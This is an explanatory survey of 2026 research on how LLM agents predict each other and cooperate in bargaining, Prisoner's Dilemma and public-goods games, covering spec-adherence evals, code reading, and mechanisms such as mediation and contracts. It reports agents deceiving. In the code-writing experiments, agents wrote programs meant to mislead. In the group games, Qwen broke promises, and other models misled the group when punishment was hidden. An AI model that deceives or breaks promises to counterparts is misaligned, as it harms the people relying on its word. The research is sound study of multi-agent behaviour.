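A stranger may have no way to run the model through the calibration scenarios first. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines what an agent can learn about its counterpart from a few earlier games alone, without seeing the counterpart's model, prompt or code. In one game, two agents divide a sum of money that loses value with each round of delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price.

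The researchers built their predictor from the games of 13 agents, each running a different language model with the same instructions. They then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had entered in a hackathon. These all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but had different prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor works in three steps:

1. It turns each decision into a row of a table, with the current offer, earlier offers, other public facts and a numerical summary of the dialogue.
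2. A small language model reads the same game. The predictor ignores its answer and adds its internal activations to the row.
3. A statistical model compares this row with rows from the 13 known agents and from up to 16 earlier games by the agent in question.

The researchers scored predictions of whether an agent would accept an offer by the chance that the predictor ranked a random accepted offer above a random rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the bargaining game, the best score was 0.67 with no earlier games by the agent and 0.83 with 16. In the price negotiation, the best score with 16 games was 0.85. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 16 games and asked what the agent would do, it scored 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in the price negotiation. Its forecasts of the next bargaining offer were worse than always guessing the average.

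An agent can learn a lot about a stranger from a few games, but only if it can tell which games the stranger played. Without that information, the bargaining score fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Shapira and colleagues also made their predictions from recorded games, so the agents could not react to being predicted.

### Following a published rule

Forecasts could also be based on the rules an AI company publishes for how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow it, using 596 short conversations that each test one clause. In one conversation, the developer's instructions limit the model to a single haiku per response and the user asks for three, so the model must write only one to comply. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six models tested, graded all the responses, including its own.

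| Model | Responses that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

To see what such rates would mean for cooperation, suppose a developer publishes the rule "cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors", and its agent follows the rule a fraction a of the time in both cases. Then p is a and q is 1 − a, so cooperating with the agent pays if

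a − (1 − a) > 1/2, or a > 3/4.

An agent that followed this rule 89% of the time would pass easily, while one that followed it 72% of the time would narrowly fail. A rule can therefore be worth relying on even if agents sometimes break it.

The measured rates can't be assumed to hold in other settings, though. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they give every prompt equal weight. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, with no tricks or agentic tasks. The model usually gains nothing by breaking the rule here, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it gains 1. Some of the improvement between model generations may also come from changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models.

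*SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour. For each statement, the system generated prompts designed to bring out the behaviour, then asked the developer's own model to judge the responses. A developer passes only if its document, its model's conduct and its model's judgement all agree. The audit found gaps of up to 20%. Results also varied by subject, so an overall adherence score is a poor guide to how well a model follows any single rule. For example, *SpecEval* reports that OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals and at presenting varied political opinions.

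When a model judges that another copy of itself has broken a rule, the copy may have ignored the rule or just interpreted it differently. A different interpretation is nearly as bad as ignoring the rule for an agent from another company, because that agent has to predict how the copy will interpret the rule when it acts.

Some developers rely mainly on a model's values and judgement rather than on rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes cultivating good values in a model from having it follow clear rules and decision procedures, and says that Claude should have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. This approach could help in cases that the people writing the rules didn't foresee, like Baier's sealed letter box. But a stranger can check whether an agent followed a clear rule more easily than whether it used good judgement.

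### Reading another agent's code

Program equilibrium requires an agent to work out what unfamiliar code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, tests this ability with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma taken from a public software library. A language model reads each strategy's Python code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running the code.

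A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without understanding the code, so the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names in a masked version of the test. In an obfuscated version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
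| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are much better with code, so these scores probably understate what a current agent could do.

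Models did worse on strategies that make random choices. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable because no reader can know in advance how those choices will turn out. For example, a strategy that cooperates with 95% probability in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten.

SPARC labels programs by whether they always cooperate with a cooperator, so tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates get the same label. A conditional cooperator also has to know which programs would cooperate with a defector, and so can be exploited, but even a reader that scored 100% would not know this. Two conditional cooperators with the usual payoffs can tolerate misjudging each other up to a third of the time, well above the best models' error rate of 12% to 16%. However, the programs in the library were written to win games or illustrate ideas, not to fool a reader, and an opponent that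 wrote its code to be misread could push the error rate higher.

### Programs that language models write

In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs as well. Two agents running Kimi K2 each submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's code and could respond to it. The agents then reviewed the game, read each other's programs and wrote new ones. They did this ten times.

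Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three aims: to maximise their own payoff, to maximise it while avoiding deception and exploitation, or to maximise it with deception allowed where it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. A player gains 1 by taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

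The agents told to avoid exploitation lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. GPT-4o, which classified the programs, found that these agents defended themselves by relying heavily on countermeasures against what the opponent's last program had done. The agents allowed to deceive were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

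The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs similar to tit-for-tat, which look only at the opponent's past moves. This is a reasonable strategy in a ten-round game, where an agent can punish defection a round later. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of repetition. It provides little evidence about whether such agents would cooperate in a single round, where they could respond to each other only by reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's policies did not converge on cooperation.

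The researchers also calculated which of the three kinds of agent would spread if higher earners became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two populations were stable: one of agents told to avoid exploitation, and one of agents told to deceive where it helped. Which one emerges depends on the starting mixture, much as it does for mutual cooperation and mutual defection among Gauthier's agents.

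### Six agents and four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested what makes different models cooperate by keeping the agents and games fixed and changing the conditions of play. Their six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was used twice, once with reasoning and once without. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and a three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common fund. They told every agent to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

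They compared play without any help to play under four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see a record of the new partner's recent games. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back.
- **Mediation.** Agents may hand their decision to a mediator that follows a public plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. It then works like the flexible lawyer in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example.
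- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a lone defector has to pay the other agent 1.5, defecting on a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other agent does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a design and the agents vote on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when every agent defects and 1 is the payoff when every agent cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff after a simulation in which users keep switching to the agents that earn more.

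| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all of the small gain came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Selection removed that gain, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, selection brought almost full cooperation. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly cited their own payoffs, so these results support the claim that agents can cooperate without shared values.

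Selection removed agents that played badly, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as the best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". But selection could only choose among the same six agents, so it couldn't produce a new one designed to exploit the others, as a developer might. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

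Scores under contracts varied widely between agents. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would get from universal cooperation, because contract payments can move gains from one agent to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and was sometimes too generous to agents that defected. GPT-4o scored 0.45.

The two best mechanisms also need the most outside help, because someone has to carry out the mediator's plan or transfer the payments. With repetition, each agent can reward or punish the other only through its own later moves, so the score of 0.587 is better evidence of what agents can achieve by predicting and responding to each other. That score still depends on the agents meeting again, which two strangers settling one small deal won't do.

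### Why records of conduct did badly

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in these games. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for the fuller reputation record, and for the simple one if we accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. A lack of incentives therefore doesn't explain the low scores for reputation.

Part of the trouble began in the first round, when no agent had a record. In the common-fund game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the agents other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in that round. These defections went on their records, and in later rounds agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. An agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record, which its next partner may mistake for exploitation and punish in turn, so a few early defections can spread through the whole group. When the same two agents keep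 meeting, the retaliation stays between them.

A good record did not help much either. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record at all. (Everyone lacks a record in the first round, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as play continued.)

Agents did worse with the fuller record, even though it should have solved the problem of punishment by showing whether the victim of a defection had defected before. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in what he calls strategic legibility, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and decide what to do. A contract specifies the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record, the agent first has to interpret it. In their reasoning, agents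 expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

Shortening the record improved cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits this explanation. But lowering the chance of another round also improved cooperation, even though it should have made cooperation less attractive, and nobody has explained this result.

At least three other explanations are possible, and Tewolde mentions the first two. First, the agents could vote on a contract or mediator but had no way to agree on a norm for reading records, such as "a defection against a defector doesn't count". Second, the proposals and votes may themselves have helped, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Third, the system enforced the terms once the agents had accepted a contract or delegated to a mediator, whereas a record doesn't bind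 an agent's next move.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Researchers could test the effect of the norm by printing it beside each record, and the effect of voting by letting someone else write the contracts. To test enforcement, they could let agents publish explicit conditional rules that they remain free to break. This last test matters most for the claim that predictability, in the form of visible and reliable rules, is enough for cooperation without an enforcer. Shi and colleagues' experiments with announcements suggest that some models would often break such rules.

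### Differences between models

The same model can cooperate in one setting and defect in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in single rounds when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it chose the cooperative action in 75% of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas written as realistic stories. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice.

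Across 15 models, cooperation rates in these stories ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% and Gemini 3 Flash in 18%. Cobben and colleagues also tried several changes to the games' rules, and mediation improved outcomes most, as might be expected from the earlier results.

Models from different companies also differ in how they play repeated games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

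Some of the gap in this comparison may come from differences in the models' opponents. Sixteen of the models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

The changes between generations are easier to interpret because the models in each series below faced the same kinds of opponents. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini could turn a fairly cooperative agent into one that nearly always defects, even with the same instructions.

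Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. These rates show whether a model responds to its opponent's behavior, which an average rate of cooperation does not.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
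| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

With these payoffs, an agent gains by cooperating in one round if doing so makes the other agent at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next. The first four models in the table meet this threshold, and the last three do not. The two small GPT-5 models are the most predictable in the table, but they give the other agent no reason to cooperate. The differences may overstate the effect of a single move because they pool all opponents. A model that has settled into cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against a constant defector would show a large difference even if it no longer reacted to individual moves.

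Most games had a known length of ten rounds, so the last round shows how the models act when nobody can punish them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Both models usually cooperated in the first nine rounds, so an observer could not have told from those rounds alone which would defect in the tenth.

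Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that it mentions fairness in its reasoning even in the last round. He grants that Claude may just not reason backwards from the last round. The difference matters to a counterpart because an agent that overlooks a chance to defect may notice it after an upgrade, while an agent that values cooperation might pass it up again.

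A counterpart also cannot assume that any of these rates will hold for the model in every setting. *More at Stake* concludes this because it found that payoff size and language both affect cooperation.

### Promises in groups

Models in groups show another difference between what they announce and what they do. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.32 tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole, so an agent earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

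The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. In groups that consisted of a single model and could not communicate, the results were:

| Model | Rounds with a contribution | Average contribution, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.00 |

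These rates may not be very stable. In a second experiment with no communication and no manager, Gemini contributed in only 55.5% of rounds and Grok in 4.5%.

When the agents could send public messages, the average cooperation rate across all six models rose from 59% to 92%. Claude doubled its contributions, reaching the full 20 tokens. Private messages, which only one other agent could read, helped much less, and Gemini cooperated less with private messages alone than with no messages. Public messages let all the agents form the same expectation, which they need if each is willing to contribute when the others do.

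Qwen made 143 explicit promises to contribute particular amounts and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Its overall rate of misleading statements varied with the setting and reached 33.5% when all messages were public. Grok, which contributed almost as little as Qwen when left alone, rarely misled anyone. Two agents with similarly low cooperation can therefore differ greatly in how reliable their announcements are.

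Seyedin and colleagues then gave one agent, the manager, the power to punish and reward the rest. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100%. Qwen's rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group got its manager, but it kept misleading the others. When nobody could see who had been punished or by whom, all the other models except DeepSeek began to mislead too. GPT-4o's rate of misleading, for example, rose from 0% to 2.4%.

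In mixed groups with an elected manager, all agents, including Qwen, cooperated in 99% to 100% of rounds. Without a manager, the mixed groups that included Qwen cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less. Cooperation stayed at 99.5% in a group of four copies of Claude and one of Qwen, but when both Qwen and Grok were present, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the twentieth round. A group can apparently sustain cooperation more easily with one uncooperative member than with two. These agents met for 20 rounds, though, and could adapt to each other.

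### From games to deployment

An experimenter tells the agents what every outcome is worth, who the players are and when the game ends. In a real deal, each agent has to estimate what the other stands to gain, and may not know whether they will meet again. An agent's user may also have conflicting goals. Most of the experiments measured models' default behavior and didn't include opponents built to exploit them. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents, richer settings and harm to outsiders among the questions his group is still studying.

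To show strangers that its purchasing agent cooperates with cooperators and not with defectors, a company would have to test the agent against both. If the agent actually cooperates 90% of the time with cooperators and 10% of the time with defectors, about 70 tests of each kind are enough to measure the difference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. These tests would be cheap, but the result would cover only one version of the agent, one kind of deal and one range of stakes. It would apply to real deals only if the agent couldn't distinguish the tests from them. The company would have to repeat the tests after each update and check the last deal in a series separately, since Gemini 3 Pro's behavior in earlier rounds did not predict its behavior in the tenth.

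Strangers would also need to see the results. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report how well a model follows each behaviour in their published specification, or explain why they didn't test it. It also recommends reporting serious violations and continuing to measure adherence after release. But an operator can change an agent's behaviour with a prompt, so a report on the underlying model wouldn't be enough. The 91 hackathon agents ran on closely related models and still differed enough that knowing which agent had played which game improved the forecasts.

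Tewolde proposes a similar document, called a mechanism card, for the platforms where agents meet. It would state what a mechanism such as a contract system needs in order to work, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, and how it performed and failed. A developer could then see whether cooperation on a platform depended on the agents' own policies or on the platform's power to carry out their agreements.
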